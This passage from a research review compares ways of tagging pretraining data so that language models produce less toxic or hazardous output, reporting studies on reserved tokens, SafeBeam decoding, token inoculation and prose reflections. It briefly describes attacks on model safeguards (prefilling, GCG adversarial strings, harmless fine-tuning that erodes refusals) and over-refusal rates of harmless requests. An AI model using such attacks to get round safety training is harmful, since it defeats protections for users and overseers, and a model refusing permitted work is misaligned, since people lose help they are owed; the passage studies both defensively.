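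Most of the 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA comes from the trivia site's address, which raised the score by 6.2 points, while the 4chan address lowered it by 1.1. The prompt had no solved examples, so the trivia address may have helped by making it clear that the text was a quiz. The comparison doesn't include the standard model, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on tagged training.

To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments. The prompt was either empty or the address en.wikipedia.org. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models. The tagged model given the address had the lowest score, and the standard model with an empty prompt scored several times higher.

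This is the closest the study comes to testing a harmfulness tag, but it isn't a direct test. The models wrote freely, without hostile prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the Wikipedia address would still work if a prompt asked for abuse. It also affects much more than harmfulness, because it makes the model write like an encyclopedia, a style with few insults. A developer who wants a polite chatbot or a violent but inoffensive crime novel needs a tag that changes less.

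### How much of the effect comes from ordinary meaning

The standard model was not trained with addresses as tags, but it became less toxic when the text began with one. Its training data presumably included enough text about Wikipedia, and enough pages that mention the site, for it to learn what tends to follow the site's address. A readable tag can therefore work through what the model learned from both ordinary text and tagged documents, while a hashed tag can work only through what it learned from tagged documents.

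Mukherjee and colleagues measured the two contributions for geography. They wrote 1,700 pairs of questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency releases census numbers, and gave the country and continent in the prompt. They then counted the pairs in which the model preferred the appropriate answer to both questions. The three-billion-parameter model trained with geographic tags did so for 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. With one billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

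By this measure, most of the steering came from training on ordinary text, and training on tagged documents added a little. Country names are an extreme case, because they occur very often in ordinary text and have a stable meaning. "Toxic" and "unsafe" are common too, but they also describe things other than text, such as paint and bridges, so they may steer a model less before it has seen any tagged documents.

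The results for text quality are also mixed, and they show that training with a readable label doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it more strongly than a standard model does. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. On the health prompts, the health label with guidance at γ = 1.5 raised the score of the model trained on topic labels from 8.0 to 9.1, while the standard model stayed near 7.7. On the history prompts, however, the label "Quality Score: 5" raised the standard model's score from 5.5 to 7.0, but raised the score of the model trained on quality scores less, from 5.4 to 6.5.

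### What a hashed address could and could not do

No published experiment seems to have used hashed addresses to steer a model. Gao and colleagues report only benchmark scores for their hashed model, so we have to infer what such a tag could do from how it is made.

An operator who kept the table that maps names to strings could look up the string for Wikipedia and put it in the prompt. By the relabelling argument, a perfect learner would respond to that string exactly as it would to the real name. Some evidence suggests that real models can use arbitrary labels too. In the artificial languages described earlier, the labels were arbitrary symbols, and the models predicted text much better with them than without them.

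Inventing a new hashed address wouldn't work, because neither the address nor its parts would be associated with a particular group of documents. Unlike a made-up name such as factquizmaster.com, a new random string contains no familiar words. It shares fragments with thousands of existing strings, but the hashing assigned those fragments at random, so the strings that share a fragment have nothing else in common that the model could learn.

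This matters to a developer who may later want to steer towards or away from something that has no tag. Castillo and colleagues' labels offer a partial workaround, because an operator can describe a new concept as a combination of existing labels. The researchers found suitable combinations by comparing texts with and without the concept, using 144 examples per concept.

They also tried choosing labels by matching a one-sentence description of the concept to each label's written description. The resulting combinations had almost nothing in common with those derived from examples. Their average cosine similarity was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and a trained correction raised it to 0.41. A label's plain-language description can therefore be a poor guide to how the label changes the model's output.

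A single harmfulness tag doesn't need this flexibility. The operator uses the same tag that appeared in training, perhaps on millions of documents, and never has to invent a new one. A cooldown, meaning a final stretch of training without tags, could be a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues steered their model after a cooldown, and the real addresses still worked. But names such as Wikipedia still appear in ordinary text during a cooldown, while a hashed string disappears completely. The model might partly forget what the string stood for, and we couldn't tell from the hashed model's benchmark scores.

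### Using the model without its tag

Many prompts will have no tag. The model then has to infer the kind of text from the prompt alone, and training with tags can make it worse at this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* uses artificial languages to show when that happens. The table gives the share of unlabelled sentences that each model completed grammatically after training with labels for none, one, three or all five of the choices that defined a grammar. For the models trained with labels, half of the training sentences had them.

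| Labels in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

As before, this is probably because a model that often receives labels gets less practice at inferring the grammar from a few symbols. Probes of the models' internal states fit this account. In the models trained with three or five labels, the probes identified the grammar no better than chance after five symbols, but the gap to the unlabelled model had largely closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

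For a harmfulness tag, the equivalent failure would be a model that recognises an abusive conversation after a page but misses a one-line threat. The row for one label, the closest match to a yes/no tag, is reassuring because it shows no clear loss on short prompts and a possible gain on longer ones. However, the result for five symbols varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The label also split the sentences evenly, whereas a harmfulness tag marks a small minority of documents.

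A developer could easily overlook the problem, because the loss on unlabelled text was practically the same for all four models. Even at the fifth symbol, it was 0.887 both for the model that completed 81% of sentences correctly and for the one that completed 7%.

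## How well do reserved tokens work as harmfulness tags?

In the main pretraining experiments, models trained with reserved tokens produced much less harmful output than ordinary models. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from the tokens, because the best-known study also rewrote much of its training data and changed how words are selected for the model's output.

### A good and a bad token before every sentence

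Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Sentences with toxicity low enough to pass a threshold got a token named "good", and the rest got one named "bad". They tried different thresholds and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with general ability. A stricter threshold keeps doubtful sentences from being tagged as good, but it also tags more harmless sentences as bad, which makes the bad token a weaker sign of harm.

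Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, but it complicates generation. The training loss includes the tokens, so the model learns to write them. An operator who starts a text with the good token tags only the first sentence, and the model could start the next one with the bad token. To prevent this, the operator can set the bad token's probability to zero at every step.

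The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, after training with the two tokens. It was still falling when training ended. The advantage also held when an automated attacker searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. However, Detoxify had also labelled the training data. A model could learn to avoid the words Detoxify flags and still write text that a human reader would find hostile, so the true improvement may be smaller.

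To measure the cost in general ability, Korbak and colleagues calculated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. They took N texts written by GPT-3 and averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities:

distance = (1/N) Σ log [p(x | GPT-3) / p(x | model)]

This measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so it may overstate the drawbacks of tagging. Even so, the tokens gave the best trade-off between toxicity and distance of the five methods tested. The others were deleting toxic documents, training the model to make toxic sentences less probable, and two techniques from reinforcement learning. On standard tests of ability, the tagged models roughly matched ordinary ones. On a separate task of writing Python code that follows the official style guide, deletion reduced violations more than the tokens did. The researchers did not try a descriptive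 tag.

### One token scattered through unsafe text

Maini and colleagues tested a reserved token at a larger scale, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their labeller gives each text a safety score from 0 to 5. Mild profanity such as "damn" scores 1, stereotypes or moderate violence score 3, and hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts score 5. Two models score every text and the higher score is used, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. When Minder and colleagues applied the project's classifier to a different corpus of 500 billion tokens, documents scoring 3 or higher made up 5.5% of it.

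The tag probably goes into texts that score 4 or 5. One model in locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, the research group's public list of models and datasets, has "metadata45_10p" in its name, which looks like shorthand for tagging those two scores at a rate of 10%. The standard rate is 5% of the text's length, so a 1,000-token document contains about 50 copies of the token at random positions. Rates of 3% and 10% both led to more successful attacks.

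This design makes the tag's probability a running estimate of harm. In unsafe training text, about one position in 20 holds the tag, and in safe text no position does. A perfect learner would therefore predict

p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

If the model assigns a 90% probability to a passage being unsafe, it gives the tag a probability of 4.5%, and if it assigns 0.1%, it gives the tag 0.005%.

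A side effect of the scheme is that missing tags become evidence that a passage is safe. The chance that unsafe training text runs for 100 tokens without a tag is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a model would assign a 90% probability of harm to a 100-token abusive passage based on its words alone, the missing tags lower that to about 5%. A fixed threshold, such as a tag probability of 2%, would then miss the abuse. Ranking candidate continuations of the same length avoids the problem, because each has the same number of tokens without a tag.

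#### The decoding rule

The group's decoding procedure, SafeBeam, uses such a ranking. It modifies beam search, a method that develops several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Each step of SafeBeam has four parts:

1. Extend every version with each of its most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended version, compute the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
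4. From the other half, keep the versions that are most probable as text.

Suppose SafeBeam is developing just one version, "People from the valley are", and the most likely next words are "vermin" (40%), "farmers" (30%), "lazy" (20%) and "friendly" (10%). If the tag is most probable after "vermin" and "lazy", SafeBeam drops both and continues with "farmers".

The rule discards half of the candidates whatever they contain, so it throws out good ones over tiny differences when all of them are harmless and keeps the least harmful half when all of them are harmful. It also needs more computation, because the model has to process each candidate before it can estimate what comes next. Ordinary beam search with ten versions runs the model on ten texts per step. If SafeBeam considers ten extensions of each version, it runs the model on 100.

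#### One vocabulary entry or several

The tag is probably a single vocabulary entry, though the published material doesn't quite confirm this. Maini and colleagues call it a special token, and SafeBeam reads its probability in one step. If the tokeniser split the tag into pieces, that step would probably measure the probability of the opening angle bracket, which also begins every HTML tag and so would be a poor indicator of harm.

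A follow-up study by five of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), also calls the tag a special token but describes it as "implemented as ordinary text". The researchers add that the model predicts the tag and that the loss needs no change, so "ordinary text" may mean only that they don't mask the tag in the loss. The training code would show whether the tokeniser splits the tag's name, but the project website of Maini and colleagues lists the code only as forthcoming. If the name is split, the tag is partly descriptive.

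### How much the token adds

Maini and colleagues' main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. They first trained every model as an assistant, including practice at refusing harmful requests. At that point all the models complied with almost none. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind often weakens a model's refusals, and here it exposed large differences:

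| Pretraining data | Tag | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | none | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | none | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | none | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 | none | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on that text | none | 20.0% |
| All these measures | from pretraining onwards | about 8% |
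| Standard pretraining | only when training the assistant | about 30% |

Deleting unsafe text made the model easier to attack, which supports keeping such text in some form. The other data measures cut the attack success rate to 20.0%, roughly half the rate for raw text, and adding tags cut it further to about 8%.

However, the last 12 points can't all be credited to the tag. The data measures replace unsafe text with rewritten versions, refusals and lessons, so training on tagged text presumably puts the original unsafe text back into the corpus. No model in the comparison was trained on the same text without tags. The tagged model's assistant training also included some tagged examples.

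The 8% may combine the effects of the tag and the SafeBeam decoder, because the comparison specifies the training data behind each rate but not the decoding method. SafeBeam works only with a model that has learned the tag. Before any training as assistants, the safety-pretrained models were much safer than the standard one both with and without SafeBeam (the paper gives rates of 11% and 44%). So the decoder isn't responsible for the whole improvement, but the models without SafeBeam still benefited from the rewritten data.

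Even comparing one model with and without SafeBeam doesn't isolate the tag's role in decoding. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary method picks each token at random from the ten most probable, while SafeBeam searches for highly probable text and filters it by tag. The search alone could change how often a model complies with a harmful request. Running beam search without the tag filter on the same model would separate the two effects, but neither study includes this test.

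The loss of general ability appears small. In Maini and colleagues' tests on nine benchmarks, the model trained on raw text averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with all the data measures averaged 42.9%. Their table has no row for the tagged model, but the conference abstract reports no loss of performance on general tasks. Sam and colleagues found an average of 37.2% on seven benchmarks for a model trained with the safety measures from the start, compared with 36.1% for a model trained only on safe text. Neither study tested a descriptive tag.

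### When the model should first see the token

Adding the tag after pretraining could save developers a great deal of computing. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues proposed one such method, red flag tokens, in 2025. During fine-tuning, the model learns to associate a special token with harmful text, so that generating the token can serve as a warning.

Maini and colleagues argue that adding a tag only in the assistant's training leaves the model's safety brittle. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time against a model trained this way, compared with 8% against a model that had tags from pretraining. But they describe the late-tagged model's pretraining as standard, so it apparently also missed the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Those measures alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so they could account for most of the 22-point gap. A fairer test would add late tags to the model that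 scored 20.0%. The researchers also used their own tag, so the experiment shows little about how well red flag tokens work as originally proposed.

Korbak and colleagues offer cleaner evidence that timing matters, because they used the same tokens and classifier early and late in training. They took models already pretrained in the ordinary way and trained them further with the good and bad tokens, on either 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens of text. Toxicity fell much less than in models that had the good and bad tokens from the beginning, even though the longer run was about half as long as a full pretraining run.

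Sam and colleagues varied the starting point within pretraining. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens and saw only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of them. Tagged text, rewritten text and refusals then entered the mix together. A further model saw only safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on the decoder and the test:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
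|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with optimised strings | no clear difference | 20% to 60% |

In the last test, an algorithm called GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it depends on an accurate link between the tag and unsafe text, which takes training to learn. In support, they found that early tagging made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart inside the model. But an early start also means more training on the modified data. If that data is spread evenly, a model that starts at 0% gets two and a half times as much of it as one that starts at 60%. The researchers reply that more of this data didn't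 consistently make models safer. That is true for ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam the earliest start was best in three of the four tests, so the amount of tagged text explains those results as well as timing does.

With SafeBeam, models that had the measures from the beginning refused harmless requests slightly more often than models that got them later, but the answers they did give were more often helpful. Sam and colleagues also trained models with the rewritten text and refusals but no tag. They did not train any with a descriptive tag.

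### Marking dangerous knowledge in a finished model

Toxic language is fairly easy to label because the harm is in the words. Dangerous knowledge is harder to label, since the same facts about a virus can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a reserved token for this kind of material. Their method, token inoculation, starts from models already trained as assistants, so their results are evidence about later training, not pretraining from scratch.

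The first stage is continued pretraining on 5,000 biology documents mixed with 10,000 general ones. A program compares every biology sentence with two groups of examples, one containing laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function" and the other clinical terms such as "patient" and "cohort". If a sentence is close enough to the laboratory group, the program puts the token in front of it. The researchers chose a setting that marked 40.5% of the sentences, and they excluded the token from the loss.

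The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with the token directly before each answer. The training data also includes 500 of the same questions without the token, with a refusal as the correct response, and 7,089 ordinary examples to help keep the model useful. The operator then runs the model without the token, so that it refuses hazardous questions by default. Korbak and colleagues' model, by contrast, needs the good token in the prompt to be at its safest.

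The table shows accuracy for the main model, Qwen2.5-14B. The general score combines biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without tagged answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, a method for erasing knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training blocked nearly all hazardous answers but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. Token inoculation preserved most of the model's general ability, and the model could still use its hazardous knowledge when the token was present. In a chat-format test, it answered 10.1% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 80.4% with it. A reserved token can therefore switch access to hazardous knowledge on or off almost completely, at least after fine-tuning designed for that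 purpose.

#### What marking the documents contributed

Lee and colleagues also isolated the token's effect in continued pretraining by training a second model on the same documents without marks, then fine-tuning it in the same way. This model answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 17.9% for the full method. The two scored about equally on harmless virology questions (50.4% and 48.2%). This is better evidence for the token's effect than the drop from 20.0% to 8% in Maini and colleagues' study, because both models used the same text and decoder.

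To compare models of different sizes, the researchers combined safety and usefulness into one score:

safety = 1 − (hazardous accuracy / original hazardous accuracy)

usefulness = virology accuracy / original virology accuracy

score = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness)

For the full method, safety is 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77 and usefulness is 48.2/53.6 = 0.90, which gives a score of 0.83. Without marks in the documents, the score is 0.68. The marks also helped at 7 billion parameters (0.71 against 0.43), but barely helped at 1.5 billion (0.56 against 0.55). Each figure is an average of three runs, and for some figures the runs varied widely.

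The researchers also examined how the token changed the 14-billion-parameter model's word probabilities. After the full method, the token made refusal words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" less likely and words such as "virus" more likely. When only the fine-tuning had used the token, it still made "Cannot" less likely but did not make "virus" more likely. The model seems to have learned to associate the token with a subject from the marked documents, and with the choice between answering and refusing from fine-tuning.

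With multiple-choice questions, the score was best when the marked sentences were about as hazardous as the fine-tuning questions. Marking only 25% of sentences removed fewer hazardous answers, and marking 86% lowered accuracy on harmless virology.

Even the best version refused many harmless questions. When it had to write its own answers instead of choosing from options, it refused 30.1% of the virology questions, compared with 48.2% after refusal training. It refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions.

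Lee and colleagues compared their method with refusal training and methods for erasing knowledge, but not with a descriptive tag. In Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, however, they gave the token some related meaning by setting its initial embedding to the average of eight words, including "virus", "pathogen" and "toxin". In the Qwen models, they used the average of 14 existing special tokens. Llama and Phi scored 0.64 and 0.79, while Qwen models of similar size scored 0.72 and 0.83. Using related words brought no obvious advantage, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect.

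### The nearest comparison with a readable tag

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing ordinary words with a reserved token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with the word "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each short passage, and tested it against SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. The model with readable labels complied less often than SafeLM under attacks that manipulate the prompt or the opening of the reply.

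SafeLM may not have been trained with the reserved token, though. Its description, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists safety scoring, rewriting and refusal training but no tag, and Li and colleagues describe it as a product of filtering and rewriting. The two models also differ in their training text, the amount of that text (100 billion tokens against 600 billion) and their training as assistants. The result is evidence that readable labels can work well, but not that they work better than a reserved token.

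## How well do plain-language labels and commentary work?

Models trained with readable tags write far less toxic text when the prompt contains the tag for harmless text. In the main pretraining study of such tags, sentences worked better than numerical scores, but most of the difference seems to come from how often each tag appeared. Longer commentary can also explain why a text is harmful, but it takes a lot of compute to generate. The only direct comparison of short labels with written critiques on the same documents concerns text quality, not harmfulness.

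### A score against a sentence

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 million or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each. They classed samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher (4.14% of the corpus) as toxic and samples scoring below 0.1 (34.59%) as non-toxic, and left the rest untagged. For one set of models, they put "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before non-toxic ones, whatever their exact scores. For a second set, they used sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." They trained a third set on a filtered corpus in which non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones.

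To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model about 100,000 opening phrases and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each phrase. The toxicity probability is the share of phrases that led to at least one toxic continuation. It was 35% to 37% for ordinary models. The table shows how far it fell relative to those models, averaged over the four combinations of model size and training data.

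| Training data | No tag in the prompt | Non-toxic tag in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 17% | |
| Tagged with scores | 11% | 54% |
| Tagged with sentences | 8% | 61% |

Most of the benefit depends on the tag being in the prompt. Without it, the tagged models were more toxic than the filtered ones, so an operator who can't add the tag to every prompt would do better to filter. A stricter filter, which replaced every sample that scored 0.35 or higher, did better still, cutting the smallest model's toxicity probability by 37% without any tag.

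In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the non-toxic sentence worked too, cutting the toxicity probability by 70%, but the researchers didn't train a model of that size with scores. As in Korbak and colleagues' study, the same classifier labelled the training text and evaluated the output, which may make the tags look more effective than they are.

#### How often each tag appeared

The seven-point gap between sentences and scores is not a fair measure of the wording. The non-toxic sentence went before 90% of the non-toxic samples, or 31% of the corpus, while the non-toxic score went before only 50% of them, or 17% of the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained versions with other shares, which allow a fairer comparison. These are the reductions in toxicity probability for the smallest model and the smaller dataset, with the non-toxic tag in the prompt:

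| Share of non-toxic samples tagged | Scores | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

When the same share of samples is tagged, neither format is consistently better. With 50% of the non-toxic samples tagged, the average reduction across all four combinations of model and data was 56% with sentences and 54% with scores.

The researchers settled on 50% for scores because tagging more samples didn't improve the average over their eleven tasks. Much of the shortfall came from a test of detecting biased text, where the heavily tagged model scored 47.6 and the ordinary model 50.6. Guessing would score 50, so the difference means little. Over all the tasks, the two formats performed almost equally, with scores beating filtering by 6% and sentences beating it by 6.3%.

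Even if the sentences had clearly outperformed the scores, the comparison wouldn't have isolated the effect of meaning. The scores also carry meaning, because they include the word "toxicity" and a model can learn from ordinary text that 0.1 is lower than 0.5. The sentences also varied in wording, and one asked for a "respectable" continuation, which is a broader idea than a non-toxic one. Neither the sentences nor the scores used a reserved token.

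The study also didn't test the ordinary model with the non-toxic sentence in its prompt. That model might also have become less toxic, as Gao and colleagues' standard model did when prompted with Wikipedia's address. We therefore can't tell how much of the 61% reduction required tagged training.

Another run replaced the two fixed scores with each sample's exact score to two decimal places. The toxicity probability fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed scores in the same comparison (the paper's appendix gives 49.8% for what appears to be the same fixed-score model). A likely reason is that exact scores spread the samples over dozens of tags, so each tag appears less often and the model learns it less well. Fan and colleagues, however, found that finer scores improved training speed.

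### What a longer label can add

The scores and the sentences carry the same yes/no verdict. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, arranges methods on a "compression spectrum" from full critiques to a single number. Compressing a judgement about harm into one tag leaves out the kind of harm, its degree and the reason for the judgement.

Reserved tokens can indicate the kind and severity of harm without any prose. Suppose again that a labeller flags 4% of documents, so that the verdict carries an average of 0.24 bits per document. If there are eight equally common kinds of harm, naming the kind adds 0.04 × log₂ 8 = 0.12 bits. Naming one of five equally common degrees of severity adds another 0.04 × log₂ 5 = 0.09 bits. A developer could cover every combination with 40 reserved tokens.

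Reasons are harder to encode, because no fixed list covers them. The sentence "People from the valley are vermin" might come from a forum user who means it or from a history book that quotes a dictator, and a labeller could easily flag both. A written comment could note that the forum post insults a group and that the book quotes the insult to explain a persecution. With only a tag, the model would have to learn that distinction from many examples, and the tags would be little help if the labeller flagged both texts.

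Prose can also describe the harmless properties of a text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, put short notes on topic, domain, action and people before pretraining documents. For a passage about a Mrs. Sinclair leaving for the city, the notes include "family relationships", "literature" and "departure". The finished assistant writes such notes before it answers and then follows them. Springer and colleagues use the notes to keep answers varied, not to reduce harm. But notes that list harm and genre separately might let an operator exclude abuse without changing the style. Steering with Wikipedia's address changes the style too.

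### Naming the kind of harm after each passage

Li and colleagues insert "Safe" and "Unsafe" verdicts into documents, and each "Unsafe" verdict names a category of harm, such as violence. A small classifier judges the documents in passages of up to about 100 words. Every passage gets a verdict, so a missing tag is never evidence of safety, as it can be with the token that Maini and colleagues insert at random. An end-of-text token follows each "Unsafe" verdict and teaches the model to stop writing there.

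The assistant's later training uses the same format. To separate the effects of the two stages, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without verdicts at each stage. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with under two attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of the model's reply. GCG, described earlier, searches for a disruptive string. The researchers applied it to two collections of requests.

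| Pretraining text | Assistant training | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | plain | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Verdicts | plain | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Plain | verdicts | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Verdicts | verdicts | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Verdicts and prose hints | verdicts and prose hints | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection when assistant training left them out, presumably because the model then learned to reply without them. When assistant training included verdicts, adding them to pretraining cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by more than half. The model also recognised 91% of unsafe replies instead of 80%, although slightly more of its warnings were false.

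In tests with 360-million-parameter models, frequent verdicts helped against prefilling, which succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and between 27% and 39% of the time with wider spacing.

The last row of the table comes closest to comparing a short harmfulness label with prose on the same documents. In that version, a larger model added a hint of about 15 words after each verdict. The hints describe what the next passage will contain but don't explain why anything is harmful. The improvement may occur because a model that outlines its next passage before writing it exposes a harmful plan early enough to stop.

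The hints did not make the behaviour more durable. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, with no verdicts in the data, compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 34% for the model with hints and from zero to 21% for the model with verdicts alone.

#### Why label text that a filter has passed

Filtering out harmful text doesn't stop a model from working out harmful answers from the text that remains. Li and colleagues show this with an artificial corpus about invented drugs. A sentence stating that drug B leads to heart failure is acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure is harmful.

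The researchers removed every sentence that ran in the harmful direction, from a dangerous outcome to its cause. Under a prefilling attack, a model trained on the remaining data still answered 31% of the harmful requests, because it had learned to reverse the acceptable facts. Adding verdicts to the same filtered data lowered the rate to 8%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions was only 54%, compared with 75% for the model with verdicts.

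### Giving reasons in the assistant's voice

Minder and colleagues go furthest towards explaining harm in prose. For every document that the classifier rates 3 or higher, a language model writes a first-person reflection that cites the relevant principles from a constitution of 35. A reserved token introduces each reflection. The model also writes reflections for an equal amount of harmless text, so that the reflective voice doesn't become a sign of harm.

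The researchers prevent the model from using a reflection when it predicts the rest of the document, so the model learns p(reflection | text) but not p(text | reflection). Unlike training with tags placed before a text, this gives an operator no way to steer a document by putting a reflection in front of it. The reflections influence the finished assistant through its later training, in which it answers in the same voice after the same reserved token.

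In models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, jailbreaks succeeded less often with reflections than with ordinary pretraining or filtering, whether the reflections appeared throughout pretraining or only in midtraining. On moral dilemmas, models trained with reflections from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, but adding reflections only in midtraining brought no such improvement.

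The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the assistant was trained on example answers written in the style of the reflections, not when the researchers kept the original answers to the same prompts.

#### Whether the voice or the reason matters

The researchers compared several kinds of commentary in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They mainly measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the model chose, from four options, the action that fits the constitution.

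| Change to the commentary | Effect |
|---|---|
| Third person instead of first | Close to ordinary pretraining on the constitution test, slightly better against attacks |
| Summaries instead of reflections | The same |
| Reasons for refusing added | Better on moral dilemmas, worse on the constitution test and against attacks |
| Reflections on harmful text only, or on harmless text only | Worse on the constitution test and against attacks |
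| Reflections at the end of the document | Clearly worse on the constitution test, marginally worse against attacks |

The standard first-person reflections gave the best results of these versions on both main measures. The weak result for summaries suggests that extra prose is not enough. It is more surprising that the third-person version did worse, because changing the voice needn't change the judgement or the reason for it. The reflections may help mainly because they give the model practice in how the assistant will later speak, rather than because they explain harm to it. These runs were small, though, and at this size even the standard reflections did little to improve results on moral dilemmas.

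No version replaced the reflection with a short verdict, so the study can't show what the prose adds to a tag. Its only external baseline is SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues' project that may not include their reserved token. SafeLM resisted attacks better than the models with reflections, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while they refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's base model their own assistant training, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3% and attacks succeeded more often. Much of the difference therefore came from assistant training.

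### A short label against a critique on the same documents

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares labels with critiques, but for text quality rather than harmfulness. A language model graded documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. In one version of the training data, each graded document began with one of five labels from "low" to "high". In another, it began with a critique of one or two sentences. Both kinds of annotation are ordinary text, so the experiment tests length and detail but not reserved tokens.

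The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, which had already seen 95 billion tokens, on about 106 billion more. They annotated only the maths and code documents, around 15% of the data. At test time, they put a label or a critique before each question to ask for a good answer. They also gave the same prompts to a model trained without annotations. The table lists GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, separately from the seven other benchmarks.

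| Annotations in training | Prompts at test time | GSM8K | Average of the other seven | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | labels | 29.7 | 49.3 | 46.8 |
| Labels | labels | 41.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| None | critiques | 29.7 | 52.4 | 49.6 |
| Critiques | critiques | 59.5 | 55.2 | 55.7 |

The model trained on critiques beat the one trained on labels by 2.6 points, but this may be simply because critiques make better prompts. The model trained without annotations also did 2.8 points better with critiques in its prompts than with labels. Compared with that model under the same kind of prompt, training on labels added 6.3 points and training on critiques added 6.1.

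GSM8K also accounts for nearly all of the 2.6-point lead, since the two annotated models differ by just 0.4 points on the other benchmarks. GSM8K scores are harder to interpret here because the training data includes the benchmark's practice problems. When Cui and colleagues put short labels on every document instead of 15% of them, the GSM8K score rose to 68.5, higher than with critiques.

These results weaken the case for using longer annotations as harmfulness tags in training, but prose may still have an advantage in the prompt. An operator can write a new description for each purpose instead of choosing from five labels, but has to find wording that works. Cui and colleagues did this by showing a language model examples of their critiques and asking it to describe excellent work. They did not test whether longer or more detailed critiques work better.

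### What commentary costs

Labels and commentary add few tokens to the training text. Prabhumoye and colleagues reserved 48 of every 2,048 positions for the tag, or 2.3%. The reflections by Minder and colleagues average 53 tokens, but only a tenth of documents have one, so they make up 0.55% of the training text. Commentary that the model writes itself adds more tokens in the long run, because the model generates it in every reply. The assistant trained by Li and colleagues writes a verdict after every hundred words or so, and the version with hints writes up to about 15 more words each time.

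Generating the annotations is the larger cost. Cui and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

total = 6 × model size × training tokens + 2 × annotator size × annotated tokens

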